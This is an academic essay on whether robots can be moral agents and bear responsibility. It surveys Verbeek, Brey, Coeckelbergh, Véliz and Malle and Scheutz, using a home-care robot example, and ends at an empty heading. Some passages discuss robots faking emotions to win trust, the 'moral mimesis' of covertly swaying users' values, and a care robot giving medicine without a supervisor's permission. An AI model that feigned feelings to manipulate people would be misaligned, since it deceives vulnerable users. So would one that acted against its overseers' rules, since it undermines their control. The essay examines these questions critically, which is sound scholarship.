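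Achterhuis's critics objected that such devices attack human freedom, and that people steered into good behaviour by a machine are not acting morally. They also feared that engineers would settle moral questions that belong to politics. Verbeek replies that the law limits freedom too, and few people protest against the ban on murder. He argues that technologies influence people anyway, so it is better to make that influence desirable, and that a design can tempt people without forcing them.

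The comparison with the law is the weakest part of this reply. A driver can break the speed limit in an emergency and defend the decision in court, but has no such option with a car that won't start until the seat belt is fastened. Verbeek concedes that laws also differ from products in being made democratically. But he thinks ignoring the problem would only leave the decision to designers, so he looks for a more democratic way to design products.

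Verbeek first asks designers to imagine how a product will affect what people notice and do, including people who use it in ways nobody planned. His model is Eternally Yours, a group of Dutch designers who observed that people throw most products away long before they wear out. Sigrid Smits designed velour upholstery for a couch, with a stitched pattern that is invisible at first and gradually appears with use. Sven Adolph designed a heater with ceramic shells that the owner has to arrange to direct the warmth, so people gather round it as they would a campfire. Verbeek expects owners to grow attached to these things, but he gives no figures on how long anyone kept them.

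Verbeek thinks designers should also involve the people a product will affect. He adapts constructive technology assessment, an existing method that brings users, pressure groups, companies and designers together to seek consensus while the design can still change. He thinks the method concentrates on what each party wants and neglects how the product will affect them, so he would have the participants discuss that too. Designers who deliberately steer behaviour need to be able to justify it. They can ask whether the resulting actions respect people's duties or have good consequences, and what kind of life the product encourages. Verbeek thinks such decisions should be made publicly because their effects are public.

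Ihde, a contributor to Selinger's symposium, doubts that anybody can do this well, because technologies so often turn out differently from what their designers intended. Verbeek agrees that mediation is unpredictable, but answers that designers who know about it still have a duty to make an educated guess.

If the designers of the home-care robot took this advice, they would notice that logging every dose turns a skipped pill into a recorded refusal, and that a daughter who receives an alert has to decide whether to intervene. The log draws attention to whether the patient took the pill and away from why, so nausea might go unnoticed. Relatives might also start using it to check up on the patient. The designers would discuss all this with patients, relatives and nurses before deciding when the robot should send an alert, and they would have to justify any pressure they built in, such as increasingly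 insistent reminders. They might let patients record a reason for refusing, or agree in advance which refusals stay private. The robot still couldn't judge for itself what to do about tonight's pill. The people involved would make that decision and answer for it, but the robot would have helped create the situation they faced.

### Are artefacts part of moral agents?

Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, reconstruct Verbeek's argument as three premises and a conclusion:

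- Technological artefacts actively shape people's being in the world.
- Humans and technologies no longer have a separate existence.
- Technologies have intentionality.
- Therefore, moral agency is distributed over humans and technological artefacts.

Peterson and Spahn reject all of Verbeek's premises. They accept that artefacts have important effects, but say the active party is the designer or inventor who decides to produce or sell them. They also argue that technology exists separately from people, since a solar-powered satellite would continue to exist for decades if every human being died tomorrow. Verbeek may mean only that technology affects what people regard as a person or a patient. Peterson and Spahn reply that this explains how people come to hold a belief, not whether the belief is justified. The Pope's statements also influence many people's moral judgments, but it does not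 follow that those people and the Pope have no separate existence. On intentionality, they give the example of a man-made path through an Alpine valley, which guides walkers without intending anything.

Peterson and Spahn are right about separate existence. Verbeek did write that sentence, and it is defensible only as an exaggeration. Their point about designers is less convincing, because nobody designed the parents' dilemma. In the symposium, Verbeek answers a similar objection by saying that ultrasound was not explicitly developed for medical diagnosis, and certainly not to change abortion practices. Peterson and Spahn could reply that an unintended effect is still only an effect.

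The Weak Neutrality Thesis, which they defend, is closer to Verbeek's position than its name suggests. It holds that artefacts are never moral agents or responsible for anything, but that they can change the moral evaluation of an action. For example, if a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, it matters a great deal whether there is an atomic bomb inside. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, moves further from neutrality and argues that artefacts embody values because they make certain actions more likely in given circumstances. Neither view requires treating the artefact as an agent.

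Peterson and Spahn also insist that only actions can be right or wrong, not the set of options a person has. They imagine a safe, clean source of energy that nobody will ever use, and deny that inventing it would make anything better. The scanner is a harder case for them because it affects even couples who never have a scan. Couples who would once simply have been expecting a child are now also declining a test. Perhaps Peterson and Spahn can treat declining as a new action and assess it like any other. But then the technology has changed which actions there are to assess, which is much of Verbeek's point.

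Peterson pressed the objection about intentionality further in the symposium. Verbeek had argued that binoculars and thermometers share in intentionality because they help to shape new experiences. Peterson replied that the Matterhorn does this too, and nobody thinks that mountains are part of a moral agent. Verbeek answered that he only meant that technologies help to shape human intentions, and that people who recognise this can redesign the technologies. This doesn't quite meet the objection, since the Matterhorn also shapes a climber's intentions. People can redesign scanners but not mountains. That difference is important, and it makes people responsible for the scanner, but it gives no reason to count the scanner as part of the agent.

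Another contributor, the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel, argues that it is a fallacy to infer that a part has agency because the whole does. A person can think, but it doesn't follow that the person's leg can. Similarly, even if parents and scanner together have agency, the scanner need not have any. Van de Poel adds that laws and social structures shape behaviour and can be morally criticised, although they are not agents. Verbeek replies that something can have a share in moral agency without being a moral agent. This reply is consistent, but it leaves unclear what a "share" is beyond influence.

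Peterson's other worry is that if the person and the gun together are the agent, and the person is also fully responsible, there seem to be two agents behind one shot. Verbeek says there is no need for a second agent, because people can acknowledge that a technology shaped what they did and still take responsibility for it. Everyday blame already works a little like this. *An absurdist ethics of AI* (2025), which draws on Verbeek, compares someone who carelessly knocks a person over with a driver who hits a person running across a highway. The driver may get far less of the blame, partly because the car's speed and the limited view made the person hard to see, but none of the blame passes to the car.

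### Moral factors

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, tries to keep what Verbeek noticed but drop the word "agent". Brey uses the term "moral factor" for anything that helps determine a moral outcome or somebody's moral behaviour. Factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. If the aim is safe driving, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor, a pothole that slows traffic is an accidental positive one, and oil that somebody has poured on the road is an intentional negative one. People, things and organisations can all be factors, but only people bear responsibility.

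Brey thinks we should choose concepts by their usefulness, and asks what each one reveals and hides. Calling artefacts moral agents reveals how much they matter, but hides that we deal with people and things differently. We can argue with a person, appeal to their conscience, and praise or blame them afterwards, but we can only build, alter or remove a speed bump.

Brey's vocabulary does better by that test. In his terms the scanner is an accidental factor in the parents' decision, but the dilemma is just as real and the designers have the same duties. A follower of Verbeek could object that "factor" suggests something acting from outside on a person who is already fully formed, whereas the scan helps to make the parents into decision-makers. That point is worth keeping, but Verbeek makes it in a sentence, and one can accept it without treating the scanner as part of the agent.

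Brey accepts that some robots may be more than factors. He uses the term "quasi-moral agent" for a machine that could deliberate about right and wrong but could not be morally responsible. Verbeek's theory has no such category because it was not meant to sort machines by their abilities.

### Speed bumps and humanoids

Coeckelbergh accepts that artefacts have moral consequences, some of which nobody intended, but objects that Verbeek's approach applies to all artefacts alike. People experience a humanoid robot with some intelligence as an agent, or at least imagine that they would, but they do not experience a speed bump that way. An account of how artefacts affect us cannot explain this difference.

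Verbeek's vocabulary is a poor fit for a robot with a face and a voice, although one could defend him by saying that these are simply further features through which it influences people. Of the several relations between people and technology that Ihde described, *Materializing Morality* counts only two as mediation: the embodiment relation, in which people perceive the world through a device, and the hermeneutic relation, in which they read the device. Both suit a robot that serves as an extension of its user. *The Ethics of Supernumerary Robotic Limbs. An Enactivist Approach* (2022), for instance, discusses mediation theory for extra robotic limbs that a person wears, although it ultimately prefers a different framework. A patient who argues with a care robot about a pill is talking to the robot, rather than looking through it or reading it, and may well feel that it disapproves. Coeckelbergh's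 own proposal starts from such impressions.

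## Coeckelbergh's proposal: robots that appear to be moral

Coeckelbergh, then at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, developed his proposal in two papers. In the first, from 2009, he explains how people could hold a robot responsible without knowing whether it has a mind. In the second, from 2010, he adds an argument about emotions that gives engineers a reason to build robots that seem to have them. He begins that argument by criticizing robots like the Andersons' and Winfield's, which followed rules and felt nothing.

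### The psychopath argument

The 2010 argument goes roughly like this:

1. Being moral depends on having emotions.
2. Having emotions takes consciousness, mental states and feelings. Current robots lack all of these, and it is unclear how anyone could establish that a robot had them.
3. So engineers can at most build robots that follow rules. Such robots would resemble psychopaths, and they would be dangerous.
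4. But people cannot inspect one another's emotions either, and human morality also relies on appearances.
5. So a robot that learned to create the appearance of emotions, and of being fully moral, could enter moral life. Coeckelbergh calls this a quasi-moral robot.

There is decent evidence that people need emotions to make decisions. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, recounts the case of Elliott, a businessman whom the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio studied. After a tumour and surgery damaged his frontal lobe, Elliott was emotionally numb, struggled with decisions as trivial as choosing a doctor's appointment, and took irrational risks. Damasio suspected that without emotions Elliott could not give different options different values. But a machine might get its values another way, as the Andersons' robot did from ethicists, and Malle and Scheutz deny that moral competence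 requires emotion at all.

Whether robots lack emotions depends partly on what an emotion is. William James thought it was the feeling of changes in one's own body, so a robot without feelings would have no emotions. Martha Nussbaum thinks it is more like a judgment that something outside one's control matters to one's life. A robot would need mental states to have emotions in this sense. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, rejects the common argument that machines cannot have emotions because they cannot feel, but does not claim to prove that they can have them. Danaher (2019), in *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, finds that a similar argument by Amanda Sharkey also assumes that only something biological can have emotions.

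Coeckelbergh uses psychopaths to show what an agent with rules but no feelings would be like. Nerantzi describes a 1995 study in which researchers asked psychopaths why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry. Some answered that it isn't socially acceptable. They knew the rule but treated it as a matter of etiquette. In his 2012 paper *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, Coeckelbergh repeats the warning and applies it to autonomous military robots, which he thinks would be a great moral threat without emotions.

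The comparison is weaker than it looks, because psychopaths have desires of their own and hurt people in pursuing them. A robot that hands out medicine has no such desires unless somebody builds them in. Moor made a similar point when he said engineers could leave out the temptations. Nerantzi takes the analogy seriously but limits it to AI agents that calculate the best way to reach a goal, and to psychopaths who are calculating but not impulsive or violent. She also points out that the missing emotions have different causes. Psychopaths are conscious people with an impairment, while there isn't enough evidence that AI systems feel anything.

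It is also unclear what psychopaths show about moral agency in humans. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, suggests that they may understand moral concepts well but be bad moral agents. Courts treat them more or less that way, since they hold psychopaths criminally responsible. The Common Reader's *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* reports a more radical criticism by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who has written a book against the diagnosis. He thinks experiments have refuted or failed to support virtually every claim about psychopathy. If he is even partly right, psychopaths are poor evidence for what a robot would be like.

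But the main problem is that the comparison counts against Coeckelbergh's own solution. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) argues that psychopaths are so dangerous because they can win a victim's trust and then exploit it without regret, and that an AI system's displays of empathy would be just as hollow. A quasi-moral robot would show empathy it did not feel, so in this respect it would be more like a psychopath than a robot that only followed rules would be. Coeckelbergh could reply that a robot would be harmless if it always behaved as though it cared, even when nobody was watching. That may be true, but then its reliable conduct would keep people safe, and the emotional display would add little.

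The claims about emotions and psychopaths explain at most why someone might want a quasi-moral robot. Whether such a robot could really take part in moral life depends on two other claims, that people judge one another by appearances and that appearances are therefore enough. Coeckelbergh had already defended both in 2009.

### Virtual agency and virtual responsibility

Coeckelbergh ascribes virtual agency to anything that appears to act on a mental state. To have virtual *moral* agency, it must also appear to choose freely, apply moral standards, and have moral imagination, which includes exploring the consequences of its actions and putting itself in someone else's place. Virtual responsibility is the responsibility that people ascribe to something because of how they experience it. In Coeckelbergh's view, people also ascribe responsibility to one another in this way.

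Coeckelbergh thinks that nobody can access the real mental states of others. Even Himma, whose summary of the standard account he uses, concedes that philosophers have not yet justified the belief that other human beings are conscious. Coeckelbergh infers that, on the standard account, a robot that committed mass murder would remain outside morality altogether because nobody could prove that it had a mind.

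He also thinks nobody needs access to them. Someone who kept wondering whether a colleague was a zombie or a neighbour was a hallucination would soon seem mad. In some murder trials the verdict depends on whether the defendant was responsible, but the court cannot look for free will inside the defendant's head. It reconstructs the crime and the history between the people involved, and tries to imagine the situation from each side. Coeckelbergh concludes that courts claim to establish reality but only reach appearance, and that society more or less accepts their verdicts anyway.

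Coeckelbergh therefore reverses the usual order of work. Himma had argued that engineers could not model free will until philosophers worked out what it is. Coeckelbergh proposes first building robots that appear free, or imagining them in fiction, then observing how people treat them and revising the theory to fit. For example, if people really started to love robots, philosophers would have to discuss the concept of love again.

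Coeckelbergh holds that people should ascribe responsibility to a thing only in proportion to the features it displays, so a robot that strikes you as guilty is not necessarily guilty. It is fine to treat a dog as if it had a will of its own, as long as the dog really does resemble us in that respect. Similarly, some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others. He measures adequacy against the ideal of a human agent who is free, self-conscious and rational, and also morally sensitive and imaginative. Unlike Floridi and Sanders, Coeckelbergh keeps the threshold for moral agency where it was but widens the range of things that people can treat as "others".

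By this standard, every robot in 2009 failed, and so do some people at times. Coeckelbergh thought that robots would soon appear to act on mental states, but that one which appeared free and morally imaginative might never exist. Until it does, people should blame the users and designers, who appear to be responsible agents and so have to show that they were not responsible in the particular case. (The public may be more generous, since participants in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) rated the moral agency of 14 AI systems higher than their mental faculties.)

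### Virtual blame

Coeckelbergh thinks virtual responsibility calls only for virtual blame and punishment. On the standard account, punishment has to produce an unpleasant mental state, but virtual punishment only has to produce the appearance of one. Designers could build humanoid robots that look unhappy when somebody scolds them, and a few sharp words might be enough punishment. The robot could also show regret, which people sometimes value more than suffering when they punish one another.

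Coeckelbergh explains what virtual blame would be but gives little reason to practise it. Some people think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and he notes that virtual punishment could satisfy their desire for revenge without hurting anyone. But that is an advantage only if satisfying the desire is a good thing. Others justify punishment by its benefits to society, such as preventing crime. Coeckelbergh finds no such benefit in virtual punishment and suspects that it would make society less humane.

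A rebuke would at least be useful if the robot learned from it, as Michie's noughts-and-crosses machine learned from losing a bead. But that machine learned without appearing to suffer. A robot that changes its behaviour doesn't need to look sorry too, except perhaps to reassure the person who was angry with it.

### What a designer would have to do

Coeckelbergh wrote that a robot's "artificial performance" matters more morally than its artificial intelligence. Quasi-moral robots would have to learn that performance among people. He mentioned Kismet, which Cynthia Breazeal built and in a sense raised at MIT, but he thought its learning fell far short of human moral and emotional learning.

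An obvious objection is that robots like this deceive people. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that when people feel loved or cared for by a robot, it is mostly because they mistakenly believe that it has properties it lacks. They added that people have a duty to see the world as it is. *Are emotional robots deceptive?* reconstructs the objection as three conditions that emotional communication would have to meet:

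- Good intention: the robot does not intend to deceive.
- Emotional authenticity: the robot's emotions are real.
- Ontological authenticity: the robot does not pretend to be a kind of thing that it is not.

Coeckelbergh accepts the condition of good intention, because people could hardly communicate if they suspected one another's emotions all the time. But he thinks it seldom counts against robots, because current robots can't intend anything and their designers usually just want people to accept them. Nobody objects to children's films in which rabbits talk and show emotions. He agrees with the Sparrows that it is wrong to use a robot to reduce an old person's human contact, but says the robot's deceit is not what makes it wrong.

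Coeckelbergh doubts the conditions about authenticity. Viewers respond to film characters whose emotions are entirely artificial. The idea that emotions must express an inner self is a fairly recent, Romantic one, and there is no such self in Buddhist and Taoist traditions. In response to the concern that robots pretend to be something they are not, he points out that the same robot can appear as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to treat one appearance as the real one. He also finds it paternalistic for philosophers to tell contented users that they are deluded.

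The comparison with films doesn't help much, because most people watching a film know it is one, while a patient with dementia may not know that the robot feels nothing. Coeckelbergh thinks it is sometimes permissible to deceive such a patient for the patient's own good. He may be right, but showing that deception is permissible doesn't show that the robot isn't deceptive.

Coeckelbergh asks for appropriate emotions instead of authentic ones. What is appropriate depends on the setting, and people and robots would have to learn it together. A service robot might need only a friendly expression, while a personal robot would need emotions that seemed deeper. For now, he advises designers who want people to trust their robots to avoid provoking any of the three complaints. This advice concerns how users react, so a robot could satisfy it by deceiving them so well that they never complained. He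 even guesses that, as long as people still care about authenticity, robots should express emotions as if they really felt them.

*Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a related danger called "moral mimesis", in which machines imitate moral agents to covertly influence people's values and decisions. Emotional displays can also slow work down. The survey cites an experiment with an assembly robot that apologised and gave emotional feedback. Users found it more personable than a neutral version, but the task took significantly longer.

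If a patient refused a pill, a quasi-moral care robot would look worried and ask what was wrong, as a concerned person might. It would have learned from earlier evenings what this patient experiences as care and what as nagging. Its designers would leave out displays that the patient might later resent, such as pretending to be hurt. If the patient ended up in hospital and the patient's daughter scolded the robot, it would look sorry. But unless the robot had seemed free to choose, Coeckelbergh would still blame the people who designed it and put it in the home. The proposal gives designers a lot of guidance on how the robot should behave towards the patient, but hardly any on whether it should call the nurse.

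### Are appearances enough, or only evidence?

People judge one another by appearances, but they usually treat appearances as evidence of something else. Suppose a defendant weeps in court and the judge reduces the sentence, but then a letter turns up in which the defendant boasts of faking the tears. The judge will conclude that the defendant was never sorry, not that the remorse was real until the letter arrived.

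Coeckelbergh could say that the letter is just another appearance, and that the judge has replaced one picture with a more adequate one. But it is hard to say what makes a picture more adequate, other than being closer to the truth. Perhaps it fits better with everything else people have observed. That answer is reasonable, but it means that all observations count, including those about how a robot was made.

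Looking sorry is much weaker evidence of feeling sorry in a robot than in a person. People have similar brains and bodies, so when someone looks sorry, others can draw on their own experience of what usually causes that look. When engineers have built a robot to look sorry, their design explains the look whether or not the robot feels anything.

Coeckelbergh's comparison with the theatre, one of his favourites, has the same problem. He observes that a good actor really appears to have the character's desires and emotions, and that the audience doesn't ask whether they are real. But the audience doesn't call the police when Macbeth kills the king, because they know how the performance came about. They use that knowledge to decide whom to hold responsible.

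Elsewhere, Danaher defends ethical behaviourism, which supports Coeckelbergh's proposal. It holds that if a robot consistently behaves like a being that people already accept as having moral status, they should give the robot the same status. Danaher does not deny that inner states matter, but he argues that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of them, in animals and other people as well as in robots, so it has to be sufficient. This is easier to defend than Coeckelbergh's position because it claims only that appearances are good enough evidence of inner states.

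However, ethical behaviourism is about moral patients and doesn't carry over easily to moral agents. People who wrongly treat a robot as a patient waste some care on a machine, but if they wrongly treat it as an agent, they may blame it for harm that its manufacturer should answer for. The second mistake has a victim, so it seems reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before holding a robot responsible than before being kind to it.

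### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that no amount of good behaviour would make an algorithm a moral agent. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep its promises and sometimes betray its friends, all without feeling anything. Véliz thinks that algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of the decisions they make, and that neither can be a moral agent.

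Véliz mainly argues that acting for a moral reason requires understanding why it matters, and that understanding pain requires having felt it. If someone asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie may move, but it doesn't understand what it is responding to. Similarly, a robot that carries someone's heavy shopping is only following an instruction, because it has no desire to relieve anyone's aching arms. Véliz therefore merges two of Moor's categories. She thinks nothing without feeling could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately, so only a full ethical agent could be an explicit one.

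Véliz adds that algorithms follow substitutes for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might instead tell it not to make them cry, but making a child cry is sometimes right, as when a nurse gives a vaccination. This criticism is fair against a crude rule but weaker against a robot that has learned from people over many years. It does not apply to the zombie, which by definition would behave exactly as a person does.

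Semler answers the main argument by distinguishing what pain feels like from everything else there is to know about it. An agent that had never felt pain could still know that people want to avoid it, how it changes their behavior, and that causing it is wrong. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations and act on them. This seems right about many ordinary cases, although having felt pain may well make a person quicker to notice it in others.

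Semler's reply helps Coeckelbergh only a little. Semler argues that a moral agent could lack consciousness but would still need real beliefs, a grasp of moral concepts and the ability to change its conduct for moral reasons, not just the appearance of these. So one can reject Véliz's claim about feeling and still think that a quasi-moral robot is not a moral agent.

In response to the problem of other minds, Véliz admits that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but says that she cannot prove it of rocks either, and that anyone who thinks algorithms do feel must provide the evidence. She accepts that caution might be warranted if machines became very similar to us. But she calls punishing current robots "mere staging", since locking one in a cell takes away nothing that it values.

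Her practical worry is more serious. If people blame algorithms, those who designed and deployed them escape blame and have less reason to be careful. In 2009 Coeckelbergh avoided this problem by blaming people as long as robots failed to look like moral agents. But if a robot did look like one, he would want people to ascribe responsibility to it "without hesitation". A manufacturer could then reduce its own blame by making its robots look more like moral agents. Coeckelbergh asks how to divide responsibility between a robot and the people involved, but he doesn't answer the question.

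### From appearances to relations

Coeckelbergh later thought he had framed the question badly. In *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013), he concedes to a critic, Steve Torrance, that the problem of other minds belongs to the way of thinking he wanted to replace. It starts with Descartes's demand for certainty and imagines an isolated observer facing an unknown object. Coeckelbergh now says that people already have some knowledge of the things they live with, most of it tacit, because they have relations with them.

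Coeckelbergh then criticizes a common form of argument: a thing has a certain property, anything with that property has a certain moral status, so the thing has that status. He doubts that anyone can be sure of either premise. Even if they could, the conclusion might not match how people behave. Owners of the toy dinosaur Pleo and elderly people with the robot seal Paro know that these are machines, yet they stroke them, talk to them and take care not to drop them. On the usual account, this behavior can only be irrational.

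On the relational view, a thing's moral standing comes from its relations with people, which involve more than an individual's impression of it. In a nursing home, staff and relatives may encourage a resident's attachment to Paro or disapprove of it. Calling a robot "it" or "he" already takes a moral stance, and cultures differ in how readily they treat objects as companions. Coeckelbergh therefore wants philosophers to spend less time on robots in general and more on what happens between particular people and particular robots. He doubts that relations with robots will ever be as morally demanding as relations with people. Five years later, in *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) asked for less certainty about moral standing and more caution and patience.

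The relational view is better for explaining why people treat similar robots so differently, but worse for judging when that treatment is wrong. Coeckelbergh insists that some ways of ascribing moral status are better than others, but wants people to work out which case by case. By his own account, Western societies came to include slaves and women in the moral community by arguing about properties, such as the ability to talk or to suffer. Those arguments were powerful because they did not depend on the relations of the time, which were what needed to change.

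The later work is also mostly about which robots deserve consideration, and it offers less on responsibility. A resident who treats Paro as a baby may have reason to be gentle with it, but nobody holds a baby or a robot seal responsible for what it does.

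## Malle and Scheutz's framework of moral competence

Like Coeckelbergh, Malle and Scheutz start from how people deal with one another morally, but they use this to list abilities for engineers to build. When the US Office of Naval Research agreed to fund the work, Malle said that "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical" if they interact with people and make more and more decisions (Brown University, 2014).

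### Competence instead of agency

Malle makes the fullest case for setting moral agency aside in *Integrating Robot Ethics and Machine Morality* (2016). Philosophers have proposed embodiment, consciousness, free will and even a soul as conditions for being an agent, and Malle thinks many of these raise more questions than they answer. Saying what makes an agent moral is even harder, because that requires choosing an ethical theory or explaining what goodness is.

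Malle asks instead which capacities people expect of one another, and uses the answer as a guide to what a robot might need, not as a set of conditions it must meet to count as a moral agent. These capacities come in degrees, and adults ascribe them to children in stages, without deciding exactly when a child becomes a full moral agent. Engineers could choose a robot's capacities to suit its job, so a care robot and a security robot might need different ones. They could also test each capacity with the people who will live with the robot, and improve it if those people don't accept the result.

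Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, counted four parts of moral competence. A year later, Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, counted five, because they separated the language of morality from the norms themselves:

- a system of norms
- a moral vocabulary
- moral cognition and affect, which covers noticing and judging violations
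- moral decision making and action
- moral communication

In a later handbook chapter, *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz call norms and vocabulary the constituents of moral competence and the other parts its activities. Their name for the third part, now "moral judgment", no longer mentions affect.

### A network of norms

People's norms range from the concrete, such as shaking an offered hand, to the abstract, such as respecting other people. A single act can violate several of them. Malle and Scheutz give the example of a pilot with a heart condition, whose fault violates norms at four levels of generality. A rule about pilots' health checks would be near the bottom of such a hierarchy, and a duty not to endanger others would be near the top. A robot that knew only the rule about health checks could recognise the fault but not explain why it mattered.

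Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. Queuing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a common preference, because people don't demand it of one another. On this account, to comply with a norm, an agent must know that people follow it and demand it, and must act on it for that reason.

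The demand can be weak or strong. English has a whole scale of expressions for it, from "it is suggested" to "it is required", and Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on their order. They write a norm as

N = D(A, C)

where D is a number from 0 to 1 for action A in context C. A value of 0 stands for a prohibition, 0.5 for something optional and 1 for a requirement. How widely people follow the norm appears as a range of uncertainty around the number.

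Nobody could enter all these numbers by hand. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene. Children face the same problem, and adults seldom teach them abstract rules. Instead, an adult says "that's not nice!" about something that has just happened, and the child generalises. Malle thinks a robot would have to learn in a similar way, from stories, films, conversations and corrections, so people would raise it more than program it. Olson, in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, addresses part of this task with a calculus for inferring which norms people believe in from what they say, and for detecting conflicts between their statements.

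Norms can also conflict when a robot has to act. In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle (2014) imagine Rob, a robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home. The patient is in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller. Rob has a duty to keep the patient's pain as low as possible, but it must not give any medicine without permission from a remote supervisor, whom it can't reach because the wireless connection is down. Rob knows that the painkiller would do no harm, but it will violate one of its obligations whether or not it gives the drug.

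Scheutz and Malle suggest that Rob might escape the dilemma by using Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". Rob can't get permission because the connection has failed, so it has no duty to get it, and may then also drop the rule against giving medicine without it. But Rob can obey that rule by doing nothing, so the principle gives no reason to drop it. Giving the painkiller may still be right, because the patient is suffering and the drug is harmless. If a broken connection were enough to justify giving medicine, Rob could use the same reasoning to hand out a dangerous drug.

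The later theory has a better answer. The robot gives a violation more weight the more strongly people demand the norm and the longer the violation lasts, and it chooses the action whose violations have the least total weight. Malle and Scheutz therefore don't have to choose between Ross's duties, which the Andersons used, and the consequentialism of Winfield's robot. But they haven't avoided ethical theory altogether, because they still make the moral claim that an agent should minimise the total weight of its violations, using weights that the community sets. Some people would reject this claim because they think that certain norms, such as the one against torture, should never be broken to satisfy others.

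### Words for blame

A robot needs moral words mainly to talk to people, although the words people use around it can also alert it that something moral is at stake. Malle sorts the vocabulary into words for norms ("fair", "obligation"), words for violations ("reckless", "thief") and words for responses to violations ("reprimand", "forgiveness"). Because the vocabulary is enormous, he would start a robot with typical examples.

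Malle describes a way to find the words for a robot's moral vocabulary. Voiklis and colleagues asked 300 people about 28 verbs of moral criticism. Each person rated all the verbs on one of 12 properties, such as how intense the critic's emotion was or how bad the offence had been. The intensity of the criticism and whether the critic addressed it to the offender accounted for most of the differences between the verbs. A robot that learned a few verbs for each combination of these two dimensions would be able to distinguish scolding someone to their face from complaining about them to somebody else.

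### Judging the act and judging the person

Malle and Scheutz use the example of a shopper who leaves a shop with a T-shirt she hasn't paid for. Someone who knows only this will judge that she violated a norm. But people judge her differently once they know her reason. If she had run out after a toddler heading for the road, for instance, hardly anyone would call her a thief.

Detecting the violation is the simpler judgment. To do it, a robot has to divide what it sees and hears into events and compare them with the norms for that setting. Blame takes more steps, which Malle sets out in order:

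1. Did the person cause the event, contribute to it or let it happen?
2. Was it intentional?
3. If it was intentional, what was the reason?
4. If it was unintentional, should the person have prevented it, and could they have done so?

The robot would therefore need to reason about causes, infer what people intend and work out what would have happened if they had acted differently. None of these abilities is specific to morality, and Malle sees no special moral module in the human mind. Any progress engineers make on understanding ordinary behaviour also helps with moral judgment, but a robot that misreads ordinary behaviour will blame the wrong people.

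### Emotion and free will

Malle accepts that emotions often accompany and influence moral judgments and probably help people learn norms, but he finds little evidence that moral judgment requires them. He cites, among other evidence that people can judge without much feeling, a study of criminal psychopaths, the group that Coeckelbergh used as a warning. This is compatible with Coeckelbergh's warning, since someone can correctly judge that an act is wrong and still commit it.

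The harder question is whether an agent without emotions would act well. In people, empathy and self-control restrain selfishness. Malle replies, much as Moor did about temptation, that a robot needs neither if nobody gives it selfish desires. Malle and Scheutz add that if an agent reduced other people's pain by carefully considering how they were doing, few would insist that it wasn't acting morally.

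Empathy also makes people trust one another, and Malle admits that unselfish goals can't easily replace it in this role. A few sympathetic phrases would not be enough, and he doesn't want robots to coax people into trusting them. He suggests that caring may consist largely of actions: attending to someone, putting them first, investing in them, and helping them. This goes further than Coeckelbergh's emotional display, because the robot would have to do something useful. But people take these actions as signs of caring partly because they involve sacrifice, as when a friend gives up a night's sleep to sit with you. A care robot has nothing else to do, so it would sacrifice nothing by staying.

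Malle deals with free will in a similar way. Some critics say that a moral agent needs a will that prior causes don't determine. According to Malle's research, most people mean only that one can choose and act on the choice, reasonably free of constraints. A robot that uses what it knows to pursue its goals would have roughly that. Malle also rejects the objection that a robot can't really choose because it can't foresee all the consequences of its actions. People can't foresee them all either, and they rely on habits and experience, thinking harder when a situation looks unusual.

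A more difficult objection is that a robot built to be unselfish has no choice about being good. Malle answers that no programmer could foresee every situation, so the robot would still make mistakes, and that in a dilemma it would have to choose between options that are each partly wrong. This shows that the robot makes decisions, but it still could not be bad in the way people can, by knowing what is right and doing something else because it is easier. That difference matters little when the robot is looking after a patient, but more when people are deciding whether it deserves credit.

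### What blame is for

Malle gives a reason to practise virtual blame, which Coeckelbergh's account lacked. People criticise one another because they hope to change each other's behaviour, and criticism could change a robot's behaviour too if its makers built it to learn. The robot would have to respond to the reasons a critic gives, but it wouldn't have to fear blame or feel hurt by it. If it didn't respond, people would stop treating it as a partner, as they do with people who never listen. Malle adds that criticism works much faster than legal action.

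The condition about reasons is important because people may scold a robot for doing the right thing, and a robot that gave way to whoever scolded it would be easy to corrupt. Michie's noughts-and-crosses machine changed its play after every loss, but it could not have judged whether a complaint was fair.

Malle is right that this makes a robot a suitable target for blame meant to improve its behaviour. But people also blame those who will never get another chance to do wrong, such as a dying man who confesses to an old fraud. They seem to think he deserves it, which is hard to explain on the theory that blame is a tool for changing behaviour. On that theory, a robot can be a proper target of blame without deserving anything.

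Malle thinks that manufacturers should answer for a robot under product liability while it only carries out its programs, but that responsibility "might shift fully to the robot" once its decisions go beyond them. A full shift is hard to accept, because a company that chooses to sell a robot which learns from its customers is still partly responsible for what it does, even if the robot can take criticism.

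### Explaining and objecting

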